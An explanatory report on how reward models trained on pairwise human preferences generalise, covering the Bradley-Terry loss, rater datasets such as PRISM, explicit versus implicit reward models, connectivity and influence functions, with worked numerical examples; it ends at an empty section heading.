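# How reward models generalise from pairwise human preference judgements

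## What a reward model learns from pairwise judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train the model on human choices. A person looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training pushes the score of the picked response above the score of the other. Papers call these people annotators, labellers or users. This report calls them all raters, and calls each choice a comparison.

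Reward models matter mostly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in chatbot training. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes more of what scores well. Nearly all the text the reward model scores is new. For InstructGPT, whose approach later systems followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. It then ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, for which the language model wrote new responses that no rater had judged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

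A model can generalise from judged responses to unjudged ones by using similarity between responses or similarity between raters. If raters liked a short, direct answer to one tax question, a short, direct answer to another probably deserves a high score. If two people have made similar choices so far, one person's choices help predict the other's. Film recommendation systems use both kinds of similarity. A reward model in its usual form can use only similarity between responses because of the formula developers use to train it.

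### From a choice to a score

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert points out that the chosen response is only the better of those shown, and both may be wrong. Interfaces often collect a graded answer, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and then reduced the grades to A or B before training.

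The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real comparison as its running example. Two language models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps for its correct name, its caution or its length. The comparison doesn't record the reason, but the right score for the next response depends on it.

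To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

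The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The margin, or difference between the scores, is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2) = 1/(1 + 0.301) \approx 0.77$. The model predicts that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer 77 times in 100. A margin of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a margin of 3 gives about 95.

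Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would have given the same 77% probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A single score therefore means nothing on its own. Comparisons of scores across prompts are not reliable either, because the two responses in a judgement always share a prompt, and adding any constant to all the scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well.

Training searches for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the loss is

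$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the rater picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.46 if the rater picked the other one. If the two answers had equal scores, it would be 0.69 either way. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the comparisons. It usually goes through them only once because more than one pass tends to overfit, according to Lambert. The model uses the same parameters to score every response, so each adjustment also changes the scores of responses outside the comparison.

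The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so if it predicts that most people would pick A over B and B over C, it must also predict that most would pick A over C. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) describes how real choices could break this pattern. If people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that particular pair, they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though all their choices rest on one underlying ranking. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Most work on reward models accepts single scores as an approximation, and Lambert judges that it often works well.

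A modified language model computes the score. Developers take a trained language model, called the backbone, and replace its last layer, which predicted the next word, with a linear head. The remaining layers turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers called the representation, written $\phi(x, y)$, which is usually read off at the final token (the last word-piece of the text). The representation has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The linear head multiplies each entry by its own weight and adds up the results to get the score.

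$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$$

As Liu and colleagues observe, the margin is then $w^\top[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]$, so training a reward model with a fixed backbone is logistic regression on differences between representations. Developers usually train the backbone too, which changes the representation. Either way, two responses with the same representation must get the same score.

### Raters, pairs and empty cells

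It helps to lay the data out as a table, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. A filled cell is a comparison. Here is an invented one, where A and B stand for the two responses in each pair:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | | B |
| Ben | A | A | B | |
| Chloe | B | | A | |

Real tables are far emptier than this, and prediction means filling in a blank. A new response to a prompt that raters have already worked on adds columns in which one response is new and the other may have been judged many times. A new prompt adds columns in which everything is new, and a new rater adds an empty row. In RLHF, the reward model constantly scores new responses, often to new prompts. Once the chatbot is released, almost everyone who reads its responses is in effect a new rater, because none of their choices are in the table.

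The theory of filling in such tables comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Wu (2020), in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering and Ranking*, describes collaborative filtering as predicting one user's interests from the tastes of many users. The field grew quickly after Netflix ran a contest offering a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. A version called pairwise collaborative ranking uses choices between two items to order the items a user has not yet rated, which is very close to predicting a rater's judgements.

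Two neighbourhood methods can predict Ana's missing judgement on pair 3. The first looks for users similar to Ana. Ben made the same choices as Ana on both pairs they share, and he picked B for pair 3. Chloe disagreed with Ana on the one pair they share, and she picked A. Both facts suggest that Ana would pick B. The second method looks for similar responses, meaning ones that the same people tend to like. It finds responses whose fans also like A or B, then checks how Ana judged those. Neither method uses the text of the responses, whereas a content-based method works from the content of the items, such as a film's genre and cast or a response's text.

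Latent-factor methods learn a short list of numbers for each user and another for each item, instead of searching for neighbours. They fit these numbers so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list entry by entry, then adding the products, reproduces the known ratings as closely as possible. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for, but with films one of them might turn out to track a liking for slow dramas. Applied to raters, the same approach describes each person by a few learned weights on reward directions that all raters share.

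The Netflix ratings yield about 20 billion pairs, by Wu's count, and many people have rated the same films. But neither Netflix nor MovieLens, the other standard film dataset, comes with prepared descriptions of the films, so recommender methods had to rely on who liked what. The full text of every chatbot response is available, and a language model can turn it into thousands of numbers, but two raters may never have judged the same pair. This difference largely explains why reward models developed as content-based methods.

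### Why a pooled reward model cannot use similarity between raters

Most reward models are pooled, meaning that developers train them on all raters' comparisons together, with no information about who is judging. The reward $r(x, y)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, so the model gives the same probability, $\sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, that Ana, Ben, Chloe or a stranger picks A in pair 3.

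Training also ignores who made each judgement, because the loss has one term per comparison and no term identifies the rater. If the two entries for pair 3 were swapped, so that Ben picked A and Chloe picked B, the advice from similar users would change to A, because Ben is the one who agrees with Ana. The pooled model's loss would stay the same, with one vote for each response, so training would give the same model. By themselves, those two votes pull its prediction to 50 in 100 in both cases. Any lean towards A or B must come from comparisons of other responses whose representations resemble theirs.

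A reward model can use similarity between raters only if it has information about who is judging. A rater-specific reward model $r(x, y, u)$ takes a third input, $u$, which may be an identification number, a description of the rater or a sample of their earlier choices. The simplest version gives each rater a separate set of weights $w_u$ in the linear head. Ben's choices then help predict Ana's only if the method ties the raters' weights together, and rater-specific methods differ in how they tie them.

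This argument has a gap, because raters often write their own prompts, and a prompt can reveal a good deal about its writer. In a longer conversation the model's input also includes the earlier turns, and Lambert notes that a conversation normally continues from the response the rater chose, so the text may carry traces of the rater's past choices. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found what looks like this effect in pooled models that were given no rater identity. On one dataset the models did much worse on unseen comparisons from raters with at most a secondary education than on comparisons from the same group that had been in the training data. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences. But nearly all of these raters joined in a second round of recruitment, so the cause could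 be something else about that round. It is still safe to say that a pooled model gives two raters the same score for the same text, and that similarity between raters can affect its scores only through similarity in the text.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Testing any of this requires data that record which rater made each choice. Two public datasets do so on a useful scale, and they differ most in how often two people judge the same item.

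For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each rater filled in a survey about their background and values, then held conversations with language models, usually six. Raters chose the subjects, but some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt. The rater placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater did not see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each further turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored responses.

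Slider scores give more information than a choice because the gap between two scores also shows how much the rater prefers one response to the other. Kirk and colleagues warn that the scale adds noise to each person's ratings and that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. A gap of 20 points may reflect a strong preference for one rater but only an accidental movement of the slider for another.

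In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn, a rater picked the best of four responses, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Raters wrote many of the prompts, but the team also prepared some prompts and showed each one, with the same responses, to many raters.

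| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judged turns | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median judged turns per rater | 19 | 67 |
| What the rater gives | a score for each response | a pick of the best of four |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues count each judged turn as one comparison, although a turn with four responses contains several pairs. Scoring all four gives six pairs, while picking only the best gives three, the winner against each loser, and leaves the order among the losers unknown. Verhoeven and colleagues extracted 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of a demographically balanced subset of Community Alignment. These pairs are not fully independent, because six pairs from one PRISM turn all come from the same four slider positions and so can never contradict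 each other.

In PRISM, practically every prompt has only one rater. Verhoeven and colleagues count about 1,400 raters in the conversations, so in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt, only about one cell in 1,400 is filled. No two raters judged the same pair of responses, so their agreement can't be measured directly. The closest substitute is a cluster of near-identical prompts. Kirk and colleagues found one about whether God exists, with seven religious and seven irreligious raters, and report that preferences still differed between people when the prompt was fixed in this way. But even these raters saw different responses, so any measure of similarity between PRISM raters depends on some measure of similarity between responses.

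In Community Alignment, the shared prompts account for at least 25,820 judged turns, or 11 per cent of the total, and a standard neighbourhood method can work on those. Most of the other turns are as isolated as those in PRISM, because raters always wrote their own prompts from the second turn on.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they generated the responses. Developers usually sample several responses from a model independently, and these tend to express much the same values. Across the 21 models tested, only 15 per cent of sets of four independent responses included at least one with traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority). When they instead prompted a model to write four responses with diverse values in one go, the figure rose to 60 per cent. Community Alignment uses this method. The choice of method matters for every kind of reward model, because a preference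 for one sort of response over another appears in the data only if some pairs contain both sorts.

### Held-out accuracy and how to split the data

The standard measure of success is held-out accuracy. Researchers keep some comparisons out of training and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gets 50 per cent on average. The measure ignores the size of the margin, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the two scores are close or far apart. When raters disagree, a model that pools their judgements cannot reach 100 per cent. If six of ten raters pick A and four pick B, a model that gives the same answer for everyone can match at most six of them.

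The test's difficulty depends on what the researchers hold out. The easiest test holds out comparisons at random. Suppose a PRISM rater ranked four responses in the order A, B, C, D. If A–B and B–C are in the training data and A–C is in the test set, the model has already trained on the rater's judgements of both A and C, so the test mostly measures how well it fills gaps in a ranking it has partly seen. In conversations, the text of the second turn also includes the response that won the first, so the training data may contain the answer to a first-turn comparison in the test set.

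Splitting by prompt puts all the data for a given prompt in either the training set or the test set. Zhang and colleagues split PRISM this way for their experiments, with 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. This split measures how well a model predicts judgements of new prompts and responses by raters who may also appear in the training data. It is the natural test for a rater-specific model, which needs some of a person's choices before it can predict the rest. It may slightly overstate a pooled model's performance if the raters' writing habits reveal who they are.

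Splitting by rater puts all of a person's comparisons in either the training set or the test set. Verhoeven and colleagues chose this split to keep individual preferences from leaking into the test. They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 and held out of the other five. In PRISM, a new rater always brings new prompts, so the split tests generalisation to both at once. In Community Alignment, a new rater may have judged prompts that are also in the training set, because ten or more people judged the same responses to a shared prompt. Unless the researchers also keep each shared prompt on one side of the split, a pooled model can score well on a new rater by learning what other raters thought of the same responses. A rater-specific model has no information about a new rater's preferences until it receives a few of that person's choices,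 and its accuracy then depends on how many it receives.

Wu also raises a criticism from research on recommender systems that applies here. A random split can train on a person's later choices and test on earlier ones, which may be unrealistic because a system in use can only predict from past choices. For raters, a chronological split would train on each person's first conversations and test on the last.

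## How one comparison changes the scores of similar responses

If training updates only the linear head, a short formula gives the effect of a single comparison on the score of any other response.

To keep the notation light, write $h$ for the representation $\phi(x,y)$, with $h_c$ for the chosen response, $h_r$ for the rejected one and $h_{\text{new}}$ for a response that no rater has judged, perhaps to a different prompt. The margin is $m = w^\top(h_c - h_r)$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. As the margin grows, the loss falls at the rate $\sigma(-m)$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

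$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,(h_c - h_r).$$

One training step moves the weights a small distance against this gradient, from $w$ to $w + \eta\,\sigma(-m)(h_c - h_r)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that the developers set. The new response's score is $w^\top h_{\text{new}}$, so it changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot h_{\text{new}}^\top (h_c - h_r).$$

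*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule and uses it to explain why some reward models generalise better than others.

The learning rate only scales the update. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, so it measures how unexpected the rater's choice was. In the South African president example, the model favoured the Ramaphosa answer by a margin of 1.2, so the factor is 0.23 if the rater picks that answer. If the rater picks the Zuma answer, the factor is 0.77 and the scores move more than three times as far, in the opposite direction. Once the margin in favour of the chosen answer reaches 5, the factor is below 0.01 and the comparison has almost no further effect.

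The last factor is a dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. It equals $h_{\text{new}}^\top h_c - h_{\text{new}}^\top h_r$, the new response's similarity to the chosen response minus its similarity to the rejected one. The new response's score rises if it is more similar to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and falls if it is less similar.

Whatever the two judged responses share cancels in this subtraction. If $h_c = s + a$ and $h_r = s + b$, then $h_c - h_r = a - b$, so the shared part $s$ has no effect on any score. The two answers about South Africa are both in English and both name a politician, so the head learns nothing about either trait from this comparison. It would also learn nothing about politeness from a thousand pairs of equally polite responses, even if every rater cared about politeness.

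### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the representation has only two entries, one for caution and one for bluntness. (Single entries in real representations rarely have such clear meanings.) Let the Ramaphosa answer be $(3, 1)$ and the Zuma answer $(1, 2)$. With weights of $(0.54, -0.12)$, they score 1.5 and 0.3, as before. The difference between the representations is $(2, -1)$.

If a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 adds $0.1 \times 0.231 \times (2, -1)$, or about $(0.046, -0.023)$, to the weights. This also changes the scores of unjudged responses to other prompts, such as a careful answer about a drug dose, at $(2, 1)$, and a blunt answer about tax, at $(0.5, 3)$.

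| Response | Representation | Dot product with (2, −1) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa answer (chosen) | (3, 1) | 5 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Zuma answer (rejected) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Careful answer about a drug dose | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Blunt answer about tax | (0.5, 3) | −2 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The dose answer gains 0.07 and the tax answer loses 0.05, although the rater saw neither. The Zuma answer keeps its score because its representation is at right angles to the difference between the representations of the two compared responses. The loss decreases as the margin between those two responses grows, here from 1.20 to 1.32, and it doesn't constrain the scores of other responses.

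Even if the rater chose the response for its correct name, training still rewards caution and raises the dose answer's score, because this toy representation has no entry for correctness. Real representations are far richer, but the same thing can happen whenever a trait such as length accompanies the one the rater cared about.

The comparison's own margin grows by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert^2$, so halving the distance between the two representations makes the margin grow a quarter as much. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this as a bias in the Bradley-Terry loss. For the same prediction error, a pair with nearly identical representations gets only a weak update, because the two gradients nearly cancel. This can happen when a correct answer and a wrong one use almost the same words, even though any rater would see that the difference matters.

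### The resemblance to neighbourhood methods

Training repeats this step for every comparison. If $w_0$ is the starting value of the weights, the final score of a new response is

$$r_{\text{new}} = w_0^\top h_{\text{new}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \, h_{\text{new}}^\top (h_{c,i} - h_{r,i}),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the total of $\eta\,\sigma(-m)$ over the times training visited comparison $i$. So each training comparison casts a vote on the new response, for it if it resembles the chosen response more and against it if it resembles the rejected one more. This resembles the neighbourhood method that looks for similar items, except that the similarity comes from the text.

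Every comparison also affects the reward model's score for a response, including comparisons of responses unlike the one being scored, and the effect is larger when the model had given the result a low probability. If the data contain a hundred near-copies of one comparison, the first few raise the margin and the rest add little, whereas a plain neighbourhood method would give all hundred full weight. In a pooled model, which does not distinguish between raters, a comparison made by Ben changes Ana's predicted score exactly as much as if she had made it. Rater-specific models include a factor for similarity between raters, which the section on latent-factor models derives.

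### Explicit and implicit reward models

The update rule suggests that a reward model with a linear head should generalise well to reworded responses. If a paraphrase has nearly the same representation as the original, its score changes by nearly the same amount, even if the two share no words. Razin and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they compute the score.

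An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a linear head on the representation. An implicit reward model has no head and uses the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. This score is the basis of direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Implicit and explicit reward models can use the same backbone, data and loss, but earlier work had found that implicit models usually do worse on unseen comparisons.

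The one-token case shows why. A language model keeps a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary and computes the token's probability from that row and the representation of the prompt. Suppose the chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". If the representations stay fixed, a training step adds a multiple of the prompt's representation to the row for "yes", subtracts the same amount from the row for "no", and leaves all other rows unchanged. The implicit model's margin between "certainly" and "nope" therefore starts at zero and stays there throughout training.

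In longer responses, the implicit update compares each position in the new response with each position in the judged ones. Similarity to the chosen response raises the score where the tokens match, but can lower it where they differ. This is most likely when either token would have been plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training a model to prefer one phrasing can therefore lower the score of another with the same meaning.

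The theory assumes that the representations are fixed, so training changes only the explicit model's linear head or the implicit model's rows for the tokens. The theorem also requires one-token training responses and data that both models can fit perfectly. Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50 per cent, with ties counted as half. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that gives each training comparison a margin of at least 1. The number of test pairs it ranks correctly depends on the backbone, so the theorem guarantees good generalisation only if the representations are already well organised.

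If training also changes the backbone, the update for a small learning rate becomes

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} \approx \eta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot \nabla r_{\text{new}}^\top (\nabla r_c - \nabla r_r),$$

where $\nabla r$ is the list of rates at which a response's score would change with each parameter of the model. The form is the same, with gradients in place of representations, but the extra terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues did not bound these terms. They trained all the parameters in their experiments and checked whether the predictions still held.

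In a small controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses for the chosen side, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones for the rejected side. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but only about 2 per cent of the paraphrased pairs. This is far worse than guessing, so training had moved the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction. Because the responses were so few and formulaic, the test shows an extreme case of the mechanism.

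The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a public set of chat comparisons in which GPT-4, rather than a person, judged the responses. The researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons, repeating each run with three random seeds. They tested on 200 held-out comparisons, and on versions in which GPT-4.1 had reworded the responses with as little overlap with the original wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. They checked a sample of 40 paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid. They also used three test sets from other domains, covering mathematics and coding.

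| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better in all 18 runs on both the original and the paraphrased comparisons, and on average they stayed ahead after translation. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. The sizes of the drops support that conclusion less strongly. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by 6 to 7 points. Translation into French lowered it by almost 11 points for the explicit models and only 3 for the implicit ones, although it replaced nearly every token. If implicit models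 relied mainly on particular tokens, their accuracy should have fallen close to 50 per cent. The results also show that the explicit models' representations of the same content in two languages are far from interchangeable. GPT-4.1 may also have evened out differences in style between the chosen and rejected responses, which would make the rewritten pairs harder for any model.

The ranking reversed on RewardBench's mathematics and code, where the implicit models scored higher. The explicit models were close to guessing on the mathematics. When the researchers trained on 1,000 mathematics comparisons instead, the explicit models reached 98.8 per cent on RewardBench mathematics and the implicit ones only 51.5 per cent. But the explicit models scored 48.7 per cent on UltraFeedback, no better than chance. Their failure to transfer fits the update rule, because the direction that separates right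 from wrong solutions need not separate good from bad chat answers. The rule does not explain why implicit models often did better after a change of domain, and Razin and colleagues leave that open.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the implicit models' weakness on chat. One was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, they trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model got 99.3 per cent of the test pairs right, slightly more than the explicit one, but produced no correct cycles. The gap on chat also remained when they removed $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the implicit score, and when they gave the explicit head an average of the representations at every token of the response.

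### Margin and connectivity

Each comparison moves the weights only along the difference between its two representations. Training on a dataset therefore changes the head's weights only in the directions in which its pairs differ. If test pairs differ in some other direction, the head's weights in that direction still have their initial values.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this into a measure called connectivity. Take any two reward models $f$ and $g$ from the class under study, for instance all linear heads on a given backbone. Let $m_f$ and $m_g$ be the margins they give to a pair of responses. Connectivity is

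$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(m_f - m_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(m_f - m_g)^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is how much the two models differ, on average, on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they differ on the test pairs. The infimum is the smallest such ratio for any two models. A value near zero means that two reward models can give almost the same margins throughout the training data but very different ones on the test pairs, so the training data can't show which model is right. The definition doesn't depend on which response the raters chose, so developers could compute connectivity before anyone has judged a pair.

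For linear heads the infimum is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, so finding it means finding the least covered direction. In the earlier example of caution and bluntness, suppose training pairs differ by 2 in caution but only by 0.1 in bluntness, while test pairs differ by 1 in each, and the two differences are unrelated. The ratio is $2^2/1^2 = 4$ for caution and $0.1^2/1^2 = 0.01$ for bluntness, and connectivity is the smaller of the two, 0.01. The training data may determine how much raters value caution but leave the weight on bluntness almost undetermined.

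Good coverage isn't enough if the true margins are tiny. Suppose the true margin of a test pair is 0.8 and the model's estimate is off by 0.5. The order is still right. With a true margin of 0.2, the same error can reverse it. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two conditions in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for any threshold $k > 0$:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|m^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2 \lambda}.$$

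The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin $m^*$ is at least $k$. The second is an upper limit on the share of pairs where the model's error could be as large as $k$. It grows as connectivity falls and shrinks as more training data reduces the complexity term $C$. $D$ is a constant. The bound assumes that the model class contains the true score function. Accuracy here means agreement with that function's ranking rather than with individual raters' choices.

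In simulations with a known score function, spreading the scores out evenly without changing the order of the responses let the model learn that order from fewer comparisons. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only where the margins were already large.

They then tried the measure on four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP derives human preferences from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. For each dataset, they used 10,000 comparisons to train a linear head on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test set always came from UltraFeedback.

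| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has smaller margins than the two safety datasets but much higher connectivity, and it outperforms them. UltraFeedback performs best, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues take this as support for the theory, since neither quantity alone ranks the datasets correctly.

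Four datasets are not many for testing an explanation with two factors, though. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is no worse. A distribution has a connectivity of 1 with itself by definition, but UltraFeedback's training and test comparisons have a connectivity of 0.0009. Sampling error may be the cause, because connectivity depends on the worst of thousands of directions and a finite sample is likely to cover some of them badly. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so the accuracy column shows agreement with that model. The results fit the idea that training pairs should differ in the same ways as test pairs, but they don't establish connectivity as a precise predictor.

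In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also linked generalisation to how comparisons are arranged. They organised preference data as a tree and proved that this can reduce uncertainty about the reward by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dataset. On three language tasks, their tree-based reward model won 65 per cent of the time on average against the baseline methods.

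### Tracing a score back to training comparisons

The update rule gives the effect of one training step, but explaining a strange score in a finished reward model requires finding which comparisons are responsible. The direct way to test whether particular comparisons are responsible is to retrain without them, as Verhoeven and colleagues did on a coarse scale. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, by calculating how the trained model would change if one comparison counted slightly more in the loss.

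For a linear head, a comparison's influence on the score of a new response is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)\; h_{\text{new}}^\top H^{-1} (h_c - h_r).$$

This is the update rule with a matrix $H^{-1}$ in the middle. $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and the curvature tends to be high where many training pairs differ. $H^{-1}$ gives those directions less weight. One more comparison between a cautious and a blunt response therefore has much less influence if the dataset already has thousands like it than if it has only three. Researchers usually measure influence on the loss over a small validation set, which they choose as a standard of good judgement. They call a comparison harmful if it increases this loss.

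A large model's Hessian is too big to invert, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximated the inverse in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They also compressed each comparison's gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, reversed some of the choices to imitate a biased rater, and trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the result. In one version they reversed 6.6 per cent of the choices to favour longer responses, and in another 4.2 per cent to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The validation sets contained comparisons in which the chosen response was either helpful and concise or helpful and objective.

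The researchers tested whether influence could pick out the reversed choices. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random reversed comparison above a random untouched one, so guessing gets 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6, including two based on the distance between a training comparison and the validation set, one using nearest neighbours. Unlike distance alone, influence accounts for how badly the model fits a comparison, through $\sigma(-m)$.

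Min and colleagues also looked for bad comparisons in the original data. Human checkers reviewed the 100 most harmful comparisons according to the length test and judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged 38 of the 100 correct, so deleting the whole list would also remove many sound comparisons. "Mislabelled" here means that the checkers preferred the other response, so some cases may be honest disagreement with the original rater.

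Influence also depends heavily on the validation set. The method worked with as few as 50 validation comparisons, but the AUC dropped to 0.62 when they came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. The researchers also simulated an expert and a less skilled rater as formulas that weighted the same four quality scores differently. They used the expert's 432 comparisons as the standard and adjusted the other rater's weights according to which of its 8,218 comparisons had helped or harmed. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8 per cent, but the simulation doesn't show whether real people could use such feedback.

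Finding suspicious comparisons is useful for training only if the model improves without them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Their best result, a 1.5 per cent rise in accuracy, came from removing the most harmful 10 per cent of pairs and retraining, but it was not statistically significant. To save computation, they had also left out the original posts, so the model scored summaries without the text needed to check their accuracy.

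Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared influence functions with gradient similarity, which omits the Hessian and is therefore equivalent to the dot product in the update rule. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful comparisons. Removing the 30 per cent it ranked as most helpful reduced the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30 per cent that influence functions ranked as most helpful left accuracy at about 56 per cent. At finding harmful comparisons, gradient similarity did no better than random removal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly for harmful comparisons, which go against a consensus in the data. Yet the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were the worst, so it is hard to see why removing only one method's list should help. With only 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 percentage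 points, and much of the difference between the methods on harmful comparisons could be noise.

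## Which features of responses carry over to new cases

Under the update rule, one choice changes the scores of other responses according to how similar their representations are. The rule does not specify which traits lead a trained reward model to represent two responses similarly. If a rater picks a long, careful answer over a short, blunt one, the model could learn to reward length, care or both. Its score for a short, careful answer depends on which of these it learned.

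### Counterfactual memorisation

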